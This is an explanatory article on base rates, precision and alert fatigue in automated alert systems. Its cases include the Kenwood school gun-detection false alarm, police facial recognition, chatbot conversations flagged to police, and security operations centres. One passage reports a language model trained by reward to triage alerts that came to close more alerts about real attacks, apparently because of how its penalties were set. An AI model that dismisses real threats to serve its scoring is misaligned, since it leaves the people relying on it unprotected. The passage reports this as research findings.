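# Base rates and alert fatigue in automated alerts to police and human operators

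## How an automated alert reaches a person who must act

An automated alert is a message from a software system that prompts a person to check something or act. Burglar alarms and hospital monitors have sent these alerts for decades. Newer systems scan camera footage for guns, compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist, search uploaded files for images of child abuse, or flag chatbot conversations in which a user may be planning violence. The alerts go to police officers, emergency dispatchers, control-room staff, nurses and reviewers at technology companies.

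Most of the events these systems look for are rare. A detector that rarely flags any given harmless case may still produce more false alerts than true ones, because it checks so many harmless cases. People who receive repeated false alerts may respond later, less carefully or not at all. Researchers in medicine and computer security call this alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from those two fields and from weather forecasting.

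### From screening to response

A case from a Maryland school includes most of the stages an alert passes through. Baltimore County's public schools use a gun-detection system from Omnilert that screens footage from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Systems of this type typically run images through a classifier, a program trained on examples to score how closely each image resembles the thing sought. If the score passes a set threshold, the software issues an alert. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the system issued an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos.

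The next stage is review. According to the district's own account, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, the alert should have gone no further, because the safety office calls the police only about alerts it has validated, and other staff get the messages for information. But the principal had not noticed the cancellation. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the police officer attached to the school, who called local police for support, as ABC17 News reported. Officers arrived with guns drawn, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

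The classifier made a mistake and reviewers corrected it almost at once, but the correction did not reach someone who already had the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. According to WMAR, the state's inspector general for education later found that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, and recommended that the district review how many people get these messages. A human check helps only if everyone who might act on the original alert learns the result in time.

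The last stage is recording what happened. The Kenwood incident was unusual in drawing an official investigation. An officer who finds nothing may have no way to tell whoever sets the alert threshold, and usually nobody examines the cases that triggered no alert. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says expert review in its child-safety work occurs only when a classifier flags possible abuse, which means the experts do not see what the classifier misses.

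### Rules, matching and learned classifiers

Automated systems decide when to raise an alert in different ways. A fixed rule fires when a stated condition holds, such as a heart rate above a set limit or a prescription for a drug listed as an allergy in the patient's record. Staff can read the rule to see why it fired and what it left out, such as the patient having taken the same drug last year without harm.

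Matching compares a new item with a list of known ones. For image files, the usual tool is a hash, a string of characters that software computes from a file to identify it. A match is strong evidence that the file is a copy of one on the list, though someone may have misjudged the listed file. Matching can't detect an image that nobody has catalogued.

Learned classifiers fill that gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes a tool that OpenAI released in November 2026. It scores an image's risk from its visual characteristics, so it can detect new or altered material, including AI-generated images, and reviewers can look at the highest scores first. But the score measures only a degree of resemblance, so someone has to choose a threshold. Any threshold will leave some harmless images above it or some abusive ones below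 it, and usually both.

Companies use these methods together. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, hash-matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering). Police facial recognition combines features of file matching and classification. It compares faces with a list of wanted people, but because no two photographs of a face are identical, the software can only score how similar they are and check the score against a threshold. It therefore makes the same kinds of errors as a classifier.

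### What each recipient can check

A company reviewer works from text, often a lot of it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. However, the reviewer cannot see the person outside the chat, and OpenAI acknowledges that a user may never mention the target, means or timing of planned violence.

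An automated alert can quickly bring police to someone's home. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* describes a case in which automated systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, flagged a user's entry. A human reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it. Deputies then identified the user and detained her at home, and she faces a charge of making a written threat.

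Control-room operators usually have better means of checking an alert, because it concerns a system they already watch. An operator at a chemical plant can compare a pressure alarm with the neighbouring gauges. In a security operations centre, the office from which an organisation defends its computer networks, analysts can pull up logs from the affected machine. Both tend to be short of time more than evidence. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe how first-tier analysts sort the incoming alerts and a second tier investigates the ones that look serious. The paper distinguishes detection, which generates alerts, from screening, which selects the ones that deserve an analyst's attention.

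Dispatchers depend on callers for information. A former dispatcher writing for Police1, a police news site, says an emergency call needs a location good enough to send a crew to, routing to the right call centre, a callback number, and some idea of who is calling. A chat account with a throwaway email address may provide none of these. At the time of the article, general chatbots could not call or text 911. The former dispatcher would prefer any future "third-party AI risk alert" to arrive as data, with mandatory fields for source, time, location, confidence and contact details, so that supervisors could decide whether to turn it into a call.

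The police officer can check the most, but often only by confronting someone. London's Metropolitan Police says in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that its cameras wrongly flagged ten people in a year. Officers did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The force also says that trained officers review every alert before any action, and its figures suggest that this procedure often works. However, South West Londoner describes a man whom officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest although he had shown several documents to prove he was not the person on the watchlist. At Kenwood, officers could establish that the supposed gun was a snack only after they had drawn their own weapons. Evidence tends to improve as an alert moves towards the scene, but the harm that a mistaken check can do tends to increase too.

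### Four outcomes and four measures

Screening a case has four possible outcomes. If the event is present, the system either raises an alert (a true alert) or fails to raise one (a miss). If the event is absent, raising an alert is an error (a false alert) and not raising one is correct. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 true alerts | 198 false alerts | 288 |
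| No alert | 10 misses | 9,702 correct silences | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases in which the event is present, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true, here 90 out of 288 (90 true alerts plus 198 false ones), or about 31%.

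Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it depends on how common the event is as well as how good the detector is. Precision is the number that matters day to day for the person who receives the alerts. With these counts, more than two in three alerts are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 98% of the harmless cases.

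An alert system's precision can improve even if it finds no more true cases. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its new image classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the number of true alerts stays the same while the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. This fits the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. These results come from early internal evaluations, and the precision before or after the change cannot be calculated from the ratio alone.

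A count of alerts or reports alone fills in very little of such a table. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for its count of referrals, which are reports about users that a company sends to police on its own initiative. Without the number of conversations screened, the number flagged and the number of referrals that proved justified, readers can't tell whether the system was careful or careless.

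### The two meanings of "false alarm rate"

The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean the false-positive rate (198 out of 9,900 in the table, or 2%) or the false share of all alerts (198 out of 288, or 69%). Even specialists confuse the terms. The 2007 meteorology paper *False alarms and close calls* gave the "false alarm rate" of American tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrected the term to "ratio". It also reported that, of 26 articles in the field's journals that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

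According to ForecastWatch's *False Alarm Rate*, the accepted usage in forecasting is that the "false alarm rate" is the share of dry days wrongly forecast as wet, and the "false alarm ratio" is the share of wet forecasts that were wrong. The 2009 correction suggested "probability of false detection" and "probability of false alarm" as clearer names. But radar engineers already use "probability of false alarm" for the false-positive rate, so it is safest to state the denominator.

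London's facial recognition figures show how much a false alert rate depends on what it is a share of. The force's "false alert rate" of 0.0003% is ten false alerts out of more than three million faces. South West Londoner gives the "rate of false alerts" in 2025 as 0.56%, down from 87.5% in 2020, which only makes sense as a share of alerts. Both figures may well be right, although the second is nearly 1,900 times the first for the same technology over largely the same period.

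A system can have a low rate of false alerts per face scanned and still produce useless alerts. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the arithmetic is simple. The false alert rate was 0.0003%, as good as the Metropolitan Police's, while the precision was zero. One alert is far too few to estimate precision with any confidence, but it shows that the headline percentage is almost no help to an officer deciding whether to believe the next alert.

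When alerts pass through several stages, "false-positive rate" can refer to different quantities. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious, so it measures the person's errors at the second stage. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of all harmless network activity that triggers an alert.

### Correct alerts that need no action

An alert can be correct and still require no action, as when a camera system recognises a pistol in the holster of an on-duty police officer. Non-actionable alerts include both these and false alerts.

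Hospitals have the most developed version of this distinction. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, counts a medical alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a time set by its priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites that definition, along with studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms met it. Many of the rest may still have been accurate, set off by a real change in heart rate or oxygen that passed by itself.

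False alerts and accurate alerts that require no action need different remedies, and staff may react to them differently. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* links false alarms to apathy and mistrust among staff, and clinically insignificant alarms to distraction and to staff disabling the alarm. A better classifier can reduce false alerts, but the remedy for the holstered pistol is to change what counts as an event or who gets the message. For example, a school counsellor might be able to use an alert that gives a police officer nothing to do.

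Published figures often combine false detections with correct detections that needed no police response. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's schools have received thousands of gun alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That percentage is not the system's precision, because the remaining alerts aren't divided into snack bags mistaken for guns and real guns carried by people entitled to have them.

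### Alert fatigue and how to measure it

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alert fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave only a loose description or none. Some definitions describe a mental state. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* adopts one in which alerts take so much time and mental energy that people override relevant ones along with irrelevant ones. Other definitions describe behaviour, such as the "declining physician responsiveness" to a repeated type of alert quoted in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. For police and operators, the behavioural definition is more practical because a supervisor can observe slower, rarer or less careful responses after exposure to many alerts, especially false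 or non-actionable ones.

The three things to measure are delay, dismissal and poorer checking. Delay is the time between the alert and the response. Dismissal is the share of alerts that people override, close or never open. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues track the share never opened as an "uninvestigated rate". Poorer checking is a fall in how well people tell true alerts from false ones, which they measure as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift.

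Dismissals are the easiest response to count, but also the easiest to misread. Doctors override over 90% of drug-allergy alerts in current systems, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. But an override can be the correct decision, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating it as a synonym for fatigue or inattention. In the table of invented counts, a reviewer who dismissed 198 of the 288 alerts might have handled every alert correctly. Only checking each decision against the truth could distinguish that reviewer from one who had stopped looking. Delay is also hard to interpret, because a slow answer may only mean that the person was busy with something more urgent.

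Much of the hospital research avoids these problems by asking people how they feel. Michels and colleagues found that questionnaires were the most common method. Nine of the studies used the same one, the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, and only six observed or measured alarms and responses directly. However, hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described using mental shortcuts to skim alerts, and they often saw this as efficient and did not feel fatigued. Such staff could report no problem on a questionnaire and still miss an important alert.

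## Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 10 are real events. With a sensitivity of 90%, it raises an alert for 9 of the 10. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also raises an alert for about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless cases. That makes about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are true, so the precision is about 0.9%. Most people would still call this detector excellent, since it correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless cases and 90% of real events.

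An alert still raises the chance that a case is real from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. The system catches nine of the ten real events and leaves about a thousandth of the cases for people to review. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) assumes that a security analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour. At that rate, each day's alerts take 84 hours to review, and an analyst has about a 40% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without seeing a true alert.

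### Bayes' theorem in probabilities and odds

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this result. It converts the probability of an alert given an event, which testers can measure, into the probability of an event given an alert, which the recipient wants to know. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, true alerts make up b × s of all cases and false alerts make up (1 − b) × f, so

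precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b × s is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009, and (1 − b) × f is 0.99999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Dividing 0.000009 by the sum of the two gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%, as before.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (s ÷ f)

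The factor s ÷ f, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a real event is to trigger an alert than a harmless case is. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. The odds of a real event are about 1 to 100,000 before the alert, so they are about 900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 111, after it.

When the base rate is 1 in 100,000, a precision of 50%, meaning that half the alerts are true, requires a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% reaches that ratio if its false-positive rate is about 9 in a million, some 110 times lower than the original 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate for half the alerts to be true.

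### Why fewer false positives help more than better detection

The table shows what happens to the same million cases when one of the two rates changes.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

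Raising a detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% barely improves its precision, because it multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.11. The false-positive rate can fall much further, and every tenfold cut multiplies the odds that an alert is true by ten. Higher sensitivity still matters a great deal to the people affected by the one event in ten that the detector would otherwise miss.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is even less informative. The detector in the example is about 99.9% accurate, but a system that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 10 cases in a million. Erbacher objects to accuracy as a measure in computer security because it gives correctly ignoring a harmless case the same weight as catching an attack.

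Test data with too many real events can also hide the problem. Erbacher mentions a set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On data like that, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 99.8%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the classic statement of the problem, argued that false alerts limit the usefulness of computer intrusion-detection systems more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

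He then imagines a small office network with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records, which log what users and programs do. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, a figure he estimated from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alerts.

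With perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, it falls to 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alerts a day and at most two true ones, so precision is about 2%.

Axelsson thought that the officer would learn to ignore the alerts even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He also called his base rates subjective, but the arithmetic is still much more secure than his prediction about the officer, and it alone shows how strict the requirement is.

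He compared that requirement with the test results published at the time. For detectors that look for unusual behaviour, the only study he considered well founded showed false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target, but he doubted that they would do as well on real networks. He also expected the base rate to fall further, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Erbacher found 22 years later that false-positive rates had improved by a factor of ten at best, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

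### What counts as one case

A false-positive rate means little unless we know what counts as one event. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which gave him 100,000 events a day and one false alert at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Judging each record separately at the same rate would have produced ten false alerts a day. Precision per record would stay at about 66%, because the 20 intrusive records would still outnumber the false alerts two to one. But the officer would see two intrusions and, if the errors were scattered, ten unrelated mistakes, so only 2 of the 12 things to investigate would be real. Axelsson recognised this "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had partly sidestepped it.

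Erbacher's estimate of false alerts is very high because he counts packets, the small units in which networks carry data. He takes the average packet to be about 870 bytes, so a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume he takes from a 2011 source, gets about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them cause false alerts, there are about 443,000 false alerts an hour, and the organisation needs around 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a good argument against showing people one alert per packet, but a poor estimate of anyone's real workload, because software can group packets before anyone sees an alert. A single 10-megabyte download fills more than 11,000 packets of that size. Erbacher says that counting whole sessions, or connections, is less of a problem. He also cites a survey in which 37% of responding executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month,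 or about 14 an hour.

A vendor that quotes a video system's error rate per frame should also state how many frames go into one alert. Suppose the software on Baltimore County's 7,000 school cameras scored one frame a second from each camera over an eight-hour day, or about 200 million frames (the frame rate and hours are invented). Even at 9 false positives per million frames, staff would get about 1,800 false alerts a day if each false positive triggered an alert. The district has received only thousands of alerts since 2023, so the real error rate per frame must be far lower, or the software must combine frames, or both.

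Mixing units produces wrong answers that look reasonable. Suppose the million cases in the running example are messages, 20 from each of 50,000 accounts, and the 10 real events come from 10 different accounts. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per message gives a harmless account about a 2% chance of at least one false alert that day. The base rate also rises, from 1 in 100,000 messages to 1 in 5,000 accounts. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the precision stays at about 0.9%. But combining the false-positive rate per message with the base rate per account would give a precision of 15%.

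### Repeated screening of the same person

A system that screens people continually gives each of them many chances to trigger a false alert. Suppose now that the million cases are a million accounts, each screened once a day. The probability that a harmless account gets through a year without a false alert is 0.999^365, or about 0.69. The other 31%, more than 300,000 people, trigger at least one. About 5%, some 52,000 people, trigger two or more, and a reviewer may well take two earlier alerts on someone's file as a sign that the third is serious. With a false-positive rate of 9 in a million, about 3,300 people would trigger a false alert in a year.

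These figures assume that each day's result is independent, which is unlikely. A novelist who writes about murder, or a man who resembles someone on a police watchlist, may trigger alert after alert for the same reason, while most people never trigger any. False alerts therefore affect fewer people than they would if results were independent, but each of those people has more alerts to explain. Repeated alerts also add very little evidence, because they have the same cause.

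*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the base-rate problem in terms of users. Hackers are such a small share of users that, even with a good detector, someone who triggers an alert may be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker. Acting on every alert is then expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

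### Why a tiny false-positive rate is hard to verify

If a detector gives no false alerts when tested on a set of harmless cases, its true rate of false alerts may still be above zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical risks.

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false alerts in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and any higher rate would make the chance smaller. For small p, the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) generalizes it to other confidence levels.

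A test that produces no false alerts on 1,000 harmless cases shows only that the false alert rate is probably below 0.3%. That limit is three times the rate that produced 1,000 false alerts a day in the running example. Testers would need about 333,000 harmless cases with no false alerts to show that the rate is probably below 9 in a million.

A detector that only just met the target would usually fail this test. At a false-alert rate of exactly 9 in a million, it would produce three false alerts on average in 333,000 cases, and would produce none only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of producing none, it would need a true rate of about 0.3 in a million. Testers who get one false alert can continue, but the upper bound on the rate after n cases is then about 4.7/n, so they need about 527,000 cases in total.

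The cases also have to be independent and typical of what the system will encounter in use. A third of a million frames of the same empty corridor would be very weak evidence. Axelsson suspected a similar fault in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors carried out for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The testers had varied the attacks between the training and test data, but apparently not the harmless traffic, which he thought might explain why the false-positive rates had stayed low.

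A live system can quickly supply the number of cases a test needs. One that handles a million cases a day processes about 333,000 in eight hours. Nearly all of them are harmless, so testers need to investigate only the cases that triggered alerts and find out what was really behind each one.

### What security operations centres measure

Security operations centres rarely publish their internal records. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, draws on 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, supplied by the centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and, with better rules, about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then, software that automatically blocked some attackers also handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for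 a team of nine.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Justified activity | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

An alert counts as justified activity when a rule correctly matched what it was written to detect, but the organisation had a good reason for the activity. Outside firms testing the centre's defences at its request set off 2.7 million of these alerts, mostly while looking for a single software flaw in early 2022. About 2.6 million more were reports of faults in the logging software, unrelated to attacks.

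The 0.01% depends heavily on how alerts are counted. The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. In November 2021 an intruder set off 1,101 of them by getting into a server through a database account that had no password and using the server to scan other networks and guess passwords. Without that break-in, the share would have been about one in a million. The total also depends on how alerts are grouped. The monitoring software had merged many scans by the same attacker into single alerts, and when Yang and colleagues separated them by target, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

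Ndichu and colleagues treat the 0.01% as consistent with Axelsson's argument. True attacks were indeed rare, but a better classifier in Axelsson's sense would not remove most of the other alerts, because at least 27% of alerts concerned real attackers who failed and another 49% were correct matches. Precision was at least 27% if an alert counts as true whenever someone is attacking, but 0.01% if it counts only when someone has broken in. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from the data because the paper doesn't count the harmless activity that triggered no alert.

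The centre also missed four of the 11 attacks that succeeded between 2018 and 2022. These triggered no relevant network alert, and users or other sources found them instead. Yang and colleagues warn that their data come from one research institution with an unusually open network, and that they had no access to alerts from other tools.

The term "false positive" causes much of the confusion about such figures. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey respondent found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

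The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which no security-related event has occurred, from "benign triggers", which are the justified activity in the table above. One example was a rule that correctly detects an outdated version of Java at companies that have knowingly kept it. Other cases are harder to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because the rule correctly matched the words "drop table", which are also the command that deletes a table from a database.

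Alahmadi and colleagues concluded in *99% False Positives* that most of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. This may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study weren't especially worried about false positives. However, 12 of Alahmadi and colleagues' 20 survey respondents agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming. The samples are small and managers helped choose the participants, so the distinction between false positives and benign triggers is more useful than any of the percentages.

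When harmless activity triggers a detection rule, security teams usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many depended on a program's location or name. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those by choosing the right file name.

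Each exclusion lowers the false-positive rate, but it may also lower sensitivity. A team that watches only precision is unlikely to notice the drop in sensitivity. If the detector in the running example cut its false positives tenfold but lost half its sensitivity, its precision would rise from 0.9% to about 4%, but it would miss five or six real events a day instead of one.

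## Thresholds, second checks and ranking

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to cut false alerts, but it also misses more real events. The table shows what would happen at four thresholds with the million daily cases in the running example, 10 of which are real events. The bottom row uses the same rates as before, and the rates in the other rows are illustrative. The last column covers only the alerts that each row adds to those in the row above.

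| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Precision of the added alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.05% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| Low | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from very high to high finds two more events and adds 90 false alerts. Lowering it from medium to low finds one more event and adds 500 false alerts. Most useful classifiers behave like this, because the clearest cases score highest and each lower threshold lets in more doubtful ones. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern with their software, which raised alerts about unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Experts judged between 25%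 and 66% of the alerts to be true, and the share was highest for the most unusual decisions.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. On a chart 10 centimetres wide, with the usual horizontal axis from 0% to 100%, all four thresholds in the table would fall within a tenth of a millimetre of the left edge, too close together to tell 10 false alerts a day from 1,000. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (another word for sensitivity). On that curve the four thresholds would be spread out, with precision ranging from 33% down to 0.9%.

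Researchers often reduce a ROC curve to the area under it, called AUC or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Most of the area comes from false-positive rates that no operator could tolerate. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a malware classifier on harmless programs built with tools absent from its training data. Its AUC was 0.958, but it detected no malware at false-positive rates of 1% or less. With a million cases a day, a 1% rate produces about 10,000 false alerts a day.

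Because precision depends on the base rate, a precision-recall curve drawn from test data full of real events has to be redrawn for the base rate in actual use. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC as their main measure in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* because security centres differ in how many alerts they can review. They recommend average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, where analysts can review only a small fraction of alerts. This is usually the case when real events are rare.

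### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alert

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which neither curve shows. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation do different amounts of harm.

Let p be the probability that a case is real, C_FP the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a missed event. Staying silent costs p × C_FN on average, because silence is a mistake only if the event is real. Raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. The alert is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

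p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a real event does 100 times as much harm as a false alert, the cut-off is a 1 ÷ 101 (about 1%) probability that the event is real, so an alert can be worth raising even when it is almost certainly false.

The rule applies to each alert separately, and alerts just above the threshold are less likely to be true than the average alert. Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 401 alerts, of which only one is true, so staff handle 400 extra false alerts to avoid one miss, which counts as much as 100 false alerts. The system still seems to pass at the medium threshold because its overall precision is 1.6%. If each false alert counts as 1 and each miss as 100, the daily total is 510 at the very high threshold, 400 at the high one, 700 at the medium one and 1,100 at the low one. With the detector off, the total would be 1,000, less than at the low threshold.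 If a miss counted as much as 1,000 false alerts, the low threshold would be the best of the four.

People often set this ratio without realising it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft trial of software that sorts suspected phishing emails. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. An analyst trying to maximise points should call an email malicious if its probability of being malicious is above 20%. The trial also rewarded speed, so the actual incentives were more complicated.

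Canale trained a small language model to triage security alerts by rewarding it for good decisions. The model lost 1.5 points for closing an alert about a real attack and 1 point for sending a false alert to an analyst. Under these penalties, it scores best by closing any alert with less than a 40% probability of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale thinks the incentive may explain the change but could not test this directly, and making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results.

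The rule works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1 in 100 of the cases scored at 1% turns out to be real. Canale's trained models were not calibrated at all, since their confidence was 0.9 for every answer. The rule also assumes that a true alert prevents the harm and that all false alerts are equally harmful. If false alerts make staff less careful with the next true one, each does more harm than just taking up the time needed to check it, and the cut-off should be higher.

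The harm done by a false alert also depends on who receives it. Suppose a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as having a reviewer look at a screen unnecessarily, and 10 times as bad as sending armed officers to the wrong person. The threshold for showing the case to the reviewer would then be about a 0.1% probability of a real event, while the threshold for sending officers would be about 9%. A single threshold for both would either hide cases that a reviewer could quickly check or send officers out far too often.

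### Fixed alert budgets

Many organisations review as many alerts as their staff can handle. They rank the day's cases by score and work down from the top until time runs out, so the threshold is the score of the last case reviewed.

A budget of 15 alerts a day corresponds to the very high threshold in the table. The next 92 alerts, which nobody would review, include two real events, so 2.2% of them are true, more than twice the 1% cut-off. Stopping after 15 makes sense only if a miss is less harmful than 45 false alerts. A manager who believes a miss is as harmful as 100 false alerts has an argument for more staff. On quiet days, a generous budget makes people review alerts that aren't worth checking. If several attacks happen at once, their alerts have to share the same limited places in the queue.

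Canale compared detection methods on this basis, using a simulation of a very large company's computer network. Rules that match known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to ten false alerts a day, they found none, while the best method for combining weak signals found 71%. When Canale multiplied the simulated people and traffic by ten, one method's detection rate under the same limit fell from 62% to 32%. The software could still process the data, but each attack had to outrank ten times as much harmless activity.

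Fixing a threshold in advance does not guarantee that false alerts will stay within budget. Canale set thresholds on three simulated networks and applied them to seven others. The better methods averaged about ten false alerts a day, as intended, but each exceeded ten on two to four of the seven networks.

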